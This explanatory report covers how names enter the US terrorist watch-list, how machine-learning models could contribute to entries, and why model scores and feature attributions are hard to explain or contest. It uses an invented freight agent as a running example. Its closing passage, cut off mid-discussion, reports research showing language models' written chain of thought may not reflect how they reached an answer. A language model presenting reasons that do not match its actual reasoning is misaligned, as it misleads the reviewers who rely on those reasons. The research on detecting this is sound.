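# Accountability for machine-generated terrorist watch-list entries: opacity, human control and the right to contest

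## How a name gets onto a terrorist watch-list

A terrorist watch-list is a government's list of people it knows or suspects to be terrorists. Each entry is a record naming one person. Border officers, consulates, police and the agencies that screen air passengers check people against the list, and treat those who match an entry differently from everyone else. The officer who acts on an entry usually had no part in writing it and does not know what information it is based on.

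The main list in the United States is the Terrorist Watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset (TSDS) and formerly the Terrorist Screening Database (TSDB). It dates from 2003, when a directive from President George W. Bush merged the separate lists kept by federal agencies. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center (TSC) maintains it. The list holds identifying information, including names, dates of birth, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. The reasons for suspecting each person stay in classified files elsewhere, so that a local police officer can use the list without seeing any intelligence.

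### From a report to an entry

Viktor Lenz is an invented freight agent in Hamburg who often travels to the United States. A friendly country's security service tells an American embassy that Lenz sent money to a man who, the service believes, buys bomb parts. An analyst at a US intelligence agency then finds two older messages that mention Lenz. Officials use the term "derogatory information" for information that is said to link a person to terrorism. The analyst judges that there is enough of it and writes a nomination, which is a request to add, change or delete a watch-list entry, to have Lenz added.

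*Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the next steps. Lenz's case concerns international terrorism, so his nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NCTC keeps the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a classified database of identities and the derogatory information about them. TIDE is larger than the watch-list it feeds. It held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, and fewer than 1% belonged to U.S. persons (citizens and lawful permanent residents). Lenz's record then passes from TIDE to the TSC.

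The name of an American with no foreign connections would reach the TSC by a different route. The FBI alone investigates purely domestic terrorism and can nominate people for it. It may open a counterterrorism investigation, send a nomination to the TSC, and later ask for the entry's removal if the investigation finds no link to terrorism.

By either route, the nominating agency reviews the nomination first, then the NCTC or the FBI does, and then the TSC, which makes the final decision. Reviewers can reject the nomination at any step. All of them work for the executive branch, and no judge sees the nomination before the name goes on the list.

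### The two tests for listing

To pass the first test, a nomination must contain enough identifying information for a screener to tell whether the person at the counter is the person on the list. The name "Viktor Lenz" alone would not be enough, because many men may share it. Adding a date of birth and a passport number might be enough, though the government keeps the exact requirements secret and they differ from one part of the list to another.

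The second test is reasonable suspicion. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a later report on how local police use the list, sets out the standard. The nominator must rely on "articulable intelligence or information" which, taken together with all the circumstances, supports a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged in terrorism, has engaged in it or intends to. Preparing for, aiding or furthering terrorism also counts. "Articulable" means that the nominator must be able to state the facts, so a hunch is not enough. The bar is still low, because reasonable suspicion is weaker than the probable cause that American police need for an arrest, and far weaker than the proof a criminal court demands. An official may also list someone for something that person has not yet done but is suspected of intending to do.

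The public knows the standard but not how officials apply it. The government has not released the interagency guidance, last updated in 2023, that sets the minimum derogatory and identifying information needed to list someone. An older edition leaked, and The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013) shows that it has separate chapters for the two requirements and special rules for exceptions.

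Those exceptions put people on the list whom nobody reasonably suspects of terrorism. GAO describes "watchlist exceptions" for people who fail the second test but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. Lenz's sister could be one of them. In December 2023 a Senate committee complained that these records made the list's name inaccurate. The Washington Times (2023) reported the committee's finding that the records covered relatives of terrorists, people the military had detained, people with links to international crime, and people who had come under suspicion without any agency ever concluding that they were terrorists.

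The two best-known parts of the list, the No Fly List and the Selectee List, require more than reasonable suspicion. To put someone on the No Fly List, officials must also find that the person poses a threat of committing terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland, or a US government facility abroad and its staff, or that the person poses a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism anywhere and is capable of doing so. Either finding requires officials to predict what the person might do. People on the Selectee List are searched more closely before boarding. That list also has additional criteria, but the government withholds them.

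### What a listing does to a person

The consequences depend on which part of the list a person is in. The table follows GAO's account of the effects on U.S. persons.

| Status | Test | Examples of effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion and a threat of one of the two kinds above | The person may not board any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion and further, secret criteria | A closer search at the airport, and possibly an armed air marshal on the flight |
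| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same treatment as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists (the default) | Reasonable suspicion | Lawful permanent residents may fail to obtain citizenship or to re-enter the country |
| Watchlist exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

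Suppose the TSC puts Lenz on the Selectee List. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, receives that part of the watch-list and matches it against the passenger details airlines send. A consular officer may find the match first, when Lenz applies for a visa, and a border officer may find it again when he lands. Agencies also consult the list when people apply for passports, security clearances or transport workers' credentials, and during background checks on buyers of firearms and explosives. An entry does not oblige an agency to refuse the application or purchase. Russ Travers, a former intelligence official who helped to create the list, told CBS News (2023) that an entry means some agency has said, "This person needs a closer look."

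If Lenz rents a car and a police officer stops him for speeding, he is also screened against the list. The officer runs his details through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that American police use to look for fugitives and stolen cars. The officer receives an alert that Lenz is a potential match, with advice to call the TSC and a warning not to tell Lenz about the alert. The officer and a TSC analyst then work out whether Lenz is the person on the list.

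In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with police bodies and related organisations, officials said that their officers did not consistently make the call when they should. In 13, officials doubted that all their officers were ready to handle such a stop. Some said officers could miss the alert among the other information on the screen. GAO chose its four states partly for their high number of encounters, so these figures do not describe the country as a whole. But they suggest that when an analyst proposes a label to mean "look closer", the officer who reads it may take it to mean something else, or nothing. GAO lists wrongful arrest as one of the risks.

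The process continues after Lenz drives away. After a confirmed match, the TSC notifies the local fusion center, a state-run office that pools information about threats. Seven of the nine centers that GAO interviewed then search several databases for more about the person, and they often pass the results on to federal agencies. An entry therefore tends to lead officials to gather more information about the person it names.

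Lenz will probably never learn why any of this happens. The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the list, arguing that a terrorist who knew he was listed could change his behaviour or destroy evidence. The main exception is for U.S. persons who have been denied boarding because they are on the No Fly List. They may learn their status if they apply for redress, the administrative review of a listing.

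### How many people are on the list

The list grew from about 120,000 people in December 2003 to 1.16 million by 2017. CBS News put it at about 2 million at the end of 2023, while the Senate committee counted at least 1.8 million records. By August 2024 it had shrunk to about 1.1 million people, of whom fewer than 6,000, or roughly half of one per cent, were U.S. persons. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports similar numbers from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes.

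A change in the first test explains at least part of the fall. According to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023), the FBI had begun to require more identifying information and planned to remove older entries that fell short. Security officials admitted that some people should probably be taken off the list, and that the center lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. If the new rule accounts for most of the drop, the list had included several hundred thousand entries without the information the FBI later required to tell one person from another.

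The list now includes new kinds of people. Power 107's *Feds prevent 6,525 known, suspected terrorists from entering US* reports that Joe Kent, then the NCTC's director, said his center had identified more than 35,000 known or suspected terrorists and added them to the list by October 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the 2024 total. Kent gave no figure for removals, so the new total cannot be calculated from his figure.

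### A wider meaning of terrorism

Most of the new entries appear to come from a change in which groups the law labels as terrorist. On 20 February 2025 the State Department designated eight criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa cartel, MS-13 and Tren de Aragua (Rubio, 2025, *Terrorist Designations Of International Cartels*). By September 2026 there were 21 such groups in Latin America and the Caribbean (PBS News, 2026, *Trump list of U.S.-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*). Three Guatemalan trafficking groups followed in November, two under Treasury sanctions and one under a State Department designation (Nagle, 2026, *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists*).

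If Lenz had instead paid a shipping contact of the Sinaloa cartel in January 2025, the payment would have been a sign of drug trafficking, and it might have put him on the separate list that the TSC keeps for transnational organised crime. A month later, the same payment would have been possible aid to a terrorist organisation.

The cartel designations quickly raised the numbers. In the first month of a drive to identify cartel and gang members, the NCTC added more than 21,000 identities, according to ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025). Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reported that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 listed people that year at the Canadian and Mexican borders, about sixteen times the earlier level, and attributed the increase to the designations. Watch-list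 statistics from before and after 2025 are not directly comparable because they use different definitions.

In March 2025, the body that keeps the list changed its name from the Terrorist Screening Center to the Threat Screening Center. The FBI's announcement, which survives in Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, cited the center's work on organised crime and the eight designations as reasons. Klippenstein writes in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7* that the FBI had already made the same change in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term and undone it days later under Joe Biden. He also quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, on the 2025 change: "We're expanding the watchlist."

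The other widening concerns domestic terrorism. Trump signed two documents called National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), so when a TSC document cites "NSPM-7", the reader has to work out which one it means. The 2017 memorandum expanded the sharing of intelligence on watch-listed people and groups among federal agencies. The 2025 memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), begins with assassinations and attacks on immigration officers, attributes them to organised campaigns, and calls for a strategy to investigate everyone who takes part, including those who supply the money.

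Defenders of the 2025 memorandum can point to the violence it lists, while critics focus on how it describes the people behind that violence, whose outlook it links to "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". In *The Trump administration’s global campaign against ‘radical left terrorism’*, Haas (2026) sees a major shift away from a policy aimed mainly at foreign threats. In *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, Faiza Patel (2026) argues that the memorandum turns the system of federal and local cooperation built after 2001 on the administration's political opponents. Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, are hostile to the memorandum but accept that it gives the government no new powers. They object that it coordinates existing powers without setting standards for their use.

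The FBI's existing powers may be enough to put more Americans on the watch-list. It could already nominate them for domestic terrorism, and its nominations come out of its investigations. Kash Patel told Congress in September 2025 that domestic terrorism investigations had risen by 300 per cent. A year later the bureau was building a national center for work under the 2025 memorandum, with staff from across federal law enforcement, according to Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*. More investigations make more nominations likely. It is hard to tell from outside whether they have put many more Americans on the list, because GAO had to leave the number and make-up of listed U.S. persons out of its public report. An intelligence official told Klippenstein in late 2025 that the FBI might need time to write rules for a new category of people.

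### When a model supplies part of the suspicion

In the first version of Lenz's story, someone could put each ground for suspicion into words. A foreign service reported a payment, and an analyst found two messages. A reviewer could ask how the service knew about the payment, or whether the messages referred to a different Lenz.

Suppose instead that no foreign service mentioned Lenz. An agency runs a model, a program that has learned from examples how to turn data into an output, on the travel and payment records of several million people. The model gives Lenz a high score for resemblance to people already on the list. An analyst who would have ignored one ambiguous message rereads it with the score in mind and writes a nomination. This is a realistic prospect because the FBI asked vendors for predictive software for the TSC in March 2026, as the magazine Reason reported.

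The consular officer, the airline and the traffic policeman would see the same thing as before. The reviewer at the TSC would face a harder task, deciding whether a resemblance counts as an articulable fact about Lenz or only as a hunch expressed as a number. If Lenz ever found out, he would have to answer a suspicion that perhaps nobody in the chain could fully explain. Can an official really control such an entry, and can Lenz contest it?

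## What makes an entry machine-generated

Whether an entry is machine-generated depends on what the model did. Officials have a much easier task when software finds Lenz's name on an airline's passenger list than when it suggests he is a terrorist, even if a vendor would call both programs AI.

An entry is machine-generated if it would not exist, or would not have its present status, without the output of a model, meaning a program that learned its rule from examples. Status includes a person's place within a list. For example, ordinary intelligence may put Lenz on the Terrorist Watchlist, and a model's score may then move him to the Selectee List. Software can play a large part in screening without meeting this definition, either because it did not learn its rule from examples or because the result would be the same without its output.

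| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What a person still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A traveller's details and the existing list | A possible match | Whether the traveller is the listed person | The TSA's Secure Flight program |
| Adding data | An existing record and other databases | More information about the person on the record | Whether the information belongs to that person and matters | The software the FBI sought for the TSC in 2026 |
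| Ranking | Travellers' records, with rules or a model of risk | A flag or score for each traveller | Whom to question or search | The Automated Targeting System at US borders |
| Proposing suspects | Records of people not on the list and examples of known suspects | Names of possible suspects | Whether to investigate or nominate them | The software DataRobot was developing in 2018 |

### Matching a traveller to an entry

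Secure Flight compares each air passenger's name, date of birth and gender with watch-list records. An exact comparison would miss many listed people. The FBI's *TSC Data Search Software Requirement* (2024), a notice to software vendors, explains that people use nicknames, aliases and short forms, and that some change their names. Lenz might book a ticket as "Victor Lentz". The TSC therefore uses software that also finds names similar to the one an officer typed. It wanted a product that could search up to 50 terabytes of data.

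A looser comparison flags more listed people, but also more people who are not on the list. According to Just Security, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that 40 per cent of people first flagged as possible matches turn out not to be the listed person. This figure covers only people who were flagged, so it is far higher than the error rate for travellers in general, and it leaves out listed people whom the software missed. Officials who fear missing a bomber much more than delaying the wrong person might accept such a rate, but an officer may detain or search someone wrongly flagged before anyone clears up the confusion.

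The TSC analyst who takes a police officer's call usually resolves the possible match. GAO reports that the analyst may ask for a description of the car or search other databases before deciding. The analyst can correct the software's mistake without knowing how it compared the names, because ordinary facts such as a date of birth or a face show whether the match is right.

A mistaken match at the airport also leaves the list unchanged. It inconveniences the wrong Viktor Lenz, but nobody writes an entry about him. Name-matching software can still lead to an entry when it is used to merge and deduplicate records, uses the FBI's notice mentions. Suppose a model merges the freight agent's record with that of another Viktor Lenz, who once telephoned a bomb-maker. The call now looks like derogatory information about the freight agent. If an analyst nominates him because of it, a matching error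 has produced a machine-generated entry.

### Adding data to an entry

Software that adds data starts with someone already on record and searches other databases for passport numbers, addresses, photographs or associates. The added data can help the person on the list as well as the government. Once Lenz's record contains his passport number, an officer can quickly rule out anyone else named Viktor Lenz.

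The same search may turn up derogatory information that moves Lenz to a stricter part of the list. An analyst can check each item before attaching it, but cannot weigh what the software failed to retrieve. If the software retrieves Lenz's payment to a suspect but not the invoice showing that he was paying for a shipping container, the analyst may check the payment carefully and still misjudge him.

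Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, studied a French watch-list and SKYNET, an American program that looked for al-Qaeda members in Pakistani phone data. They argue that connecting lists to other databases, including health databases, hides where a sign of suspicious behaviour came from and makes it harder to remove a person from the list. An official who deletes an error from one database may leave copies in others, where the next search will find them.

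### Ranking travellers by risk

US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System compares the records of people crossing the border with watch-lists and with rules describing travel patterns that officials associate with crime or terrorism. European Union countries also screen air passengers against databases and predetermined criteria. A flag from such a system is only a reason to look at someone, and a border officer decides what to do about it. It can still lead to a watch-list entry if the officer finds something during a search and the resulting report supports a nomination.

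Officials may also rank the people on a list. The French watch-list that Anwar and Klonowska studied, the FSPRT, covers people suspected of radicalisation and groups them by how dangerous the authorities consider them. In 2018 the top segment held about 11,000 people, whom the domestic intelligence service followed with phone taps, location tracking and other methods. A different service watched about 4,000 people in the middle segment, and local bodies dealt with the lowest. By 2020 the authorities were actively monitoring 8,000 of the roughly 22,000 people on the list, and they did not explain the drop.

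The authorities have not published the indicators behind this ranking either, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on a model. If a model's score moved someone already on the list from the middle segment to the top, the entry's status would be machine-generated, and an intelligence service would start listening to that person's calls.

### Proposing new suspects

In the fourth job, the software deals with people nobody has listed. The Intercept examined a technical document written for contractors on a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) project. DataRobot, a Virginia company, won the contract to build predictive models for the Global Travel Assessment System, free software that DHS offers other countries for screening air passengers.

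The document required the models to make a prediction in under a second, using only ticket records and demographic details. These included details such as a passenger's name, birthday, gender, citizenship and airport of origin, and the models could also use seat numbers, credit card details and the name of the travel agent. In one example, the software would compare a passenger's age, route, length of stay and luggage with "known instances" to predict whether the passenger meant to join a terrorist group abroad. Lenz, who often travels for work on short notice, might resemble some of those instances without having done anything suspicious.

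Besides flagging passengers, the software was required to "automatically augment Watch List data with confirmed 'positive' high risk passengers". How well the evidence supports such an entry depends on what counts as confirmation. A border officer may have found a false passport and messages from a recruiter, or an analyst may merely have agreed with the software's prediction, in which case the entry would rest on little else. The document mentions analysts who review the results, but The Intercept could not establish whether they would be able to check or challenge them. The document did not require the software to explain its conclusions.

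It did require the predictions to improve as officials fed back which flags had proved right and wrong. This is a sensible way to train a model when officials can independently find out the truth. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, warned that it could become "a cycle of reinforcement". Suppose an early version flags many people who fly through Istanbul. Officials question more of them, list a few, and feed those results back. The next version then learns from extra suspects who flew through Istanbul, but no extra ones from airports where officials questioned few people.

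DHS intended the software for use by foreign governments and told The Intercept that bodies outside the United States would define the risk criteria. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that a government could remove any human review step from free software. How much a person decides would then depend on the country running the software.

INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes a more recent operation, Shams II, which used software to produce suspects in a different way. In June, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries met in Tunis for five days and extracted 108,076 images of faces from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents and AI-written scripts helped discard duplicates and poor images, leaving 6,362 faces for INTERPOL's facial recognition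 system. Trained officers and analysts reviewed the AI output, and the operation identified 126 suspects.

If facial recognition identifies a man in a propaganda video and a country then lists him, his entry is machine-generated, because officials would not have known who he was without the match. But the model supplied only his identity. Officials suspect him because he appears in the video, which a reviewer can watch, and he can reply that the man in it is someone else or that the group was holding him captive. DataRobot's software was meant to supply the reason for suspicion, and a passenger would find it much harder to answer a claim that he resembles people who joined terrorist groups.

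### What the FBI asked for

The FBI's request for the TSC could belong to either the second job or the fourth, depending on how one reads a single sentence. The public text of *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), posted on the government's procurement site on 27 March, does not mention prediction. The center wanted to automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks", including finding gaps in its data and querying outside systems to fill them.

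Reason obtained a longer document and quoted one of its six requirements, headed "Predictive Modeling Using Enhanced Data with Traceable Lineage". When new data arrives, the system must compare it with existing records for similarity, matching patterns and correlated attributes, to "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". Federated systems are separate databases that can be searched together without being merged. Reason concluded that the center wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist.

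Read literally, the sentence is a request for a prediction about where information is. For example, the system might suggest that a visa database probably holds more about Lenz. The other five requirements fit this reading. Govly's *FBI Threat Screening Center AI-Enabled Solutions RFI* (2026), a summary for contractors, lists them as a searchable store of procedures, searches across databases, automated reports with citations, questions in ordinary language, and charts and maps. The reading also fits the center's role, which is to review nominations, not write them.

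The method lends Reason's interpretation some support, though the stated purpose lends it less. Comparing new data with records of suspected terrorists is also how one would look for people who resemble them. If the new data concerns someone who is not on the list, a strong resemblance to Lenz's record could easily lead an analyst to treat that person as a possible associate. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*, a newsletter item whose writer also read the full request, says the analysis would cover only existing records, but the writer admits to not knowing what the FBI means by the requirement. The writer worries that the system could compare political beliefs, among other attributes. The request does cite NSPM-7, but both Reason and Coin Center link that reference to the 2017 memorandum on sharing intelligence.

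The literal reading better describes what the FBI asked for, but it offers limited reassurance about what analysts could do with the finished system, because a tool for finding more about listed people will also find people connected with them. The FBI declined to comment to Reason. Readers would learn more from a specification of which records the software may compare and what it may return than from the word "predictive".

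Such a system may never exist. In March the FBI issued a "sources sought" notice, which asks companies what they could supply but does not commit the government to buying anything. Coin Center wrote in August 2026 that the bureau had not gone ahead. Smith (2026), in *Agile Defense's IntelliWare Wins $145M FBI Contract*, reported that IntelliWare won a $145 million award in June for intelligence analysis at the TSC. Its parent company, Agile Defense, sells AI services and described the work as including "modernization", but nothing in the announcement connects the award with the March notice.

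### Three hard cases

Suppose a border official writes a rule that flags anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket to a certain town and checks in no luggage. A traveller named Lenz fits the rule, and after an analyst looks into him, he is nominated for the watch list. Software produced the hit, but the entry is not machine-generated, because a person chose the conditions and can be asked to defend them. The rule may remain secret from Lenz, but the officials responsible for it can still understand it.

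Several hundred such rules, all interacting, might be as hard to follow as a model, but an official could still work out which ones Lenz had met and who wrote them. The case changes if a program uses data on past suspects to limit the rule to tickets bought fewer than nine days before departure. The program has then learned part of the rule from examples, and perhaps nobody can explain why the limit is nine days.

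Graph software draws people as points and their connections as lines. It might show that Lenz shares a telephone number with a man who shares an address with a bomb-maker. If it only displays recorded connections, an analyst can check each line against a phone bill or a lease, and no model is involved. Some graph software also estimates connections that no record contains, because people with similar contacts often know each other. An entry that depends on one of those estimated lines is machine-generated. The two kinds of line may look similar on screen, so a reviewer needs to know which ones are estimated.

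The third case is a nomination whose summary was drafted by a language model, which counts as a model because it learned to write from examples. Suppose the analyst had already decided to nominate Lenz and used the program only to save typing. The entry would exist anyway, and the model produced only its wording. Now suppose the source report stated that Lenz "may have sent" money, the draft stated that he "sent" it, and a reviewer approved the nomination because of the stronger claim. Without the model's output, there would be no entry. The first entry is therefore ordinary and the second is machine-generated, even though the same program drafted both summaries.

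All three cases depend on what would have happened without the software, which even the analyst may not know. A more practical test is for a reviewer to cross out everything in the nomination that came from a model and check whether the rest still amounts to reasonable suspicion. If a score first drew attention to Lenz and an investigator then found that he had knowingly paid for detonators, the entry is machine-generated in origin, but the payment would justify it without the score. If the nomination contains only the score and one ambiguous message, crossing out the score leaves very little to support the entry.

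This check can mislead because investigators look closely at the people a model flags, and a close look will turn up an odd message or an unexplained payment for many innocent people. Evidence that looks independent of the score may have been found only because the score prompted the search. The reviewer should at least know how the search began.

### How many entries depend on a model

The US government has not published a count of machine-generated entries. Public evidence shows that the TSC uses software to match names, that DHS commissioned a model to predict which passengers were dangerous, and that the FBI has looked for more capable tools. None of it establishes that a model's score has put anyone on the Terrorist Watchlist.

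The usual descriptions of a nomination would not reveal a model's role either. GAO traces nominations to information from police, intelligence and homeland security agencies, embassies and foreign partners, and a model could have contributed to information from any of them. In the first version of Lenz's story, the friendly security service might have picked him out with a model and passed on only its conclusion, and the American analyst would have written an ordinary nomination. The FBI also had GAO remove from its public report the recorded grounds for listing the people whom local police had encountered. Agencies' inventories of their AI systems would not provide this information, because they do not count the entries those systems help to produce.

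### Why use models at all

The strongest reason to use software is volume. Without it, each of the 28 participants in Operation Shams II would have had to sort more than 770 faces a day to get through the 108,076 images, before identifying anyone. The TSC similarly lacked the staff to audit its own files regularly. Software could help to clear people as well as accuse them, by finding entries with no recent information or records that confuse two men with the same name. Just Security argues that including information that counts against a listing would encourage more care in nominations and reviews. A search tool that shows its sources, as the FBI requested, could find this information for reviewers who would otherwise have no time to look for it.

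Consistency is the other attraction. Two analysts may read the same message about Lenz differently, or one analyst may read it differently at the end of a night shift. A model with fixed settings gives the same score to the same data, and an agency can test it on old cases before using it on new people. Anwar and Klonowska doubt the promised gains in accuracy, noting that terrorist databases keep growing and still misidentify many people. A consistent program also repeats its mistakes. If it gives Lenz a high score because he sends freight through Beirut, it will also give high scores to other honest freight agents who do so, and officials will struggle to find the common error unless they can learn what the score is based on.

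## What officials and listed people cannot see in an opaque model

A model's score is opaque if the person it affects, or the official who has to act on it, cannot learn why the model produced it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of this opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company or government will not disclose how its program works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people could not understand the code or statistics even if they were given them. The third is the scale and form of learned models. Training sets thousands or millions of numbers to the values that best fit the examples. Nobody chooses these numbers for a reason they could explain, and even a specialist with full access may be unable to follow how they combine.

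| Source of opacity | The analyst or TSC reviewer | Lenz | A judge | Effect of an order to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can see the intelligence, but perhaps not the vendor's design | Can see neither | Can demand both, within the rules on classified material | Ends the secrecy for whoever receives the material |
| Lack of skill | Can ask the agency's own specialists | Must find and pay an expert | Must rely on experts | None, unless an expert also gets access |
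| Scale and form | Cannot follow the calculation | Cannot follow it | Cannot follow it | Produces the numbers but no reason, though an expert could then run tests |

American courts use a scoring tool called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from its documentation that people could follow COMPAS if its owner published it. A court order to disclose the tool would therefore let people understand most of how it works. Such an order would help much less with a deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of simple connected units, because the court would receive a very long list of connection strengths. If an agency tells a judge that nobody can explain Lenz's score, the judge needs to know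 whether that is because the model is too complicated or because the vendor's contract forbids disclosure.

### A score of 0.93

Suppose the analyst receives a score of 0.93 for Lenz from a model with 400 inputs, and the agency looks into anyone who scores above 0.80. The score measures resemblance, not the chance that Lenz is a terrorist, so 0.93 does not mean 93 per cent. The analyst also cannot tell from the score which inputs mattered.

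A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. Suppose only two inputs matter in Lenz's case: his payments to a shipping firm in Beirut and his habit of buying tickets a day or two before he flies. The software replaces one or both with values from other travellers' records and calculates the average score each time.

| What the model receives about Lenz | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither the payments nor the late tickets | 0.05 |
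| The payments only | 0.25 |
| The late tickets only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.93 |

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. The payments add 0.20 if they come first (0.25 minus 0.05) and 0.78 if they come second (0.93 minus 0.15), which averages 0.49. The late tickets add 0.10 or 0.68, which averages 0.39. The two shares total 0.88, the difference between Lenz's score of 0.93 and the 0.05 the model gives without either fact. With 400 inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually uses a sample of them.

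The analyst now knows which records to check first, but cannot tell from the payments' share of 0.49 that nearly all of Lenz's score comes from the combination. The payments alone would have left him far below 0.80.

The shares also depend on whose records the software uses to replace the values it hides. If it draws on other freight agents, many of whom pay firms in Beirut and book late, hiding Lenz's values will hardly lower the score, and both shares will shrink. Both calculations are correct, but they compare Lenz with different people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), concludes that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them.

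A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. For Lenz, the explanation might be that his score would have been 0.25 if he had bought the tickets at the usual time. This is easier to understand than a list of shares, and it shows the analyst that the booking dates need to be accurate. But it is only one possible answer, because ordinary payments would have lowered the score to 0.15. The software has to choose which change counts as smaller, and Rudin objects that this may differ from person to person. Lenz might find it easy to book earlier, while another agent might have clients who never give him a week's notice. The explanation also gives no reason for treating late booking as a sign of terrorism. An agency would hesitate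 to release it because it shows people how to avoid a flag.

With an inherently interpretable model, the analyst would not need a separate explanation, because a person can follow the model itself. The model might be a scorecard that gives two points for paying a firm under investigation and one point for a ticket bought less than three days ahead, and refers anyone with three points. The analyst can add up Lenz's points and see that the card takes no account of his job. But the card cannot show whether the firm deserves to be under investigation, or whether three points have anything to do with terrorism. If the agency keeps the card secret, Lenz learns nothing from it.

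### When explanations disagree

An analyst who tries two attribution methods on Lenz's score may get two different lists of reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

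Researchers can now explain much of this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense, because the methods often measure different things, as the two comparisons for Lenz did. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being broken, but this also leaves an agency free to pick whichever method makes its model look best.

Inputs that rise and fall together, as a freight agent's payments and flights to Beirut would, create another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful (match what the model computes), stable (stay the same when the agency retrains the model) and complete (rank every input) all at once. If the payments and flights carry nearly the same information, the model may rely mainly on the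 payments after one training run and mainly on the flights after the next, and predict equally well both times. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them.

Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models nearly removed it, but meant reporting some inputs as tied. Their result concerns which inputs a model relies on overall, not one person's score. An agency could truthfully tell a court in March that its model relies mostly on payments, then retrain it on the same data and truthfully say in April that it relies mostly on flights.

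Explanations of individual scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the person. Parv Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict from census data whether people had high incomes, then grouped their ages into bands without retraining it. Depending on the bands, the share of the explanation that the SHAP method attributed to age changed greatly for between 45 and 94 per cent of the 120 people examined, even though the model's prediction for them stayed the same. SHAP was not necessarily wrong, because banding also changes the age the model receives. But the ranking of inputs by importance hardly changed, so at least in this experiment it was much safer to rely on than the size of each input's share.

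The analyst may do better to test the model directly to answer a specific question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. Running the model many times on altered inputs can work better if the question is clear. The analyst could replace the Beirut firm with one in Rotterdam and see whether Lenz's score stays above 0.80. An expert working for Lenz could run the same test only with access to the model, which is a good reason to seek disclosure even when nobody can interpret the numbers inside it.

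### When a language model writes the reasons

The analyst might instead give Lenz's file to a language model and ask for an assessment with reasons. The result will read like a colleague's memo, so a reviewer may easily take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. Many language models also write out a series of steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking aloud, which often but not always gives some insight into their reasoning.

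Early experiments gave reason to doubt that a model's written reasons show how it reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how, in 2023, researchers added a suggested wrong answer to a question or reordered the multiple-choice options. These changes could alter the model's answer without altering the reasons it wrote. In other tests, researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on them.

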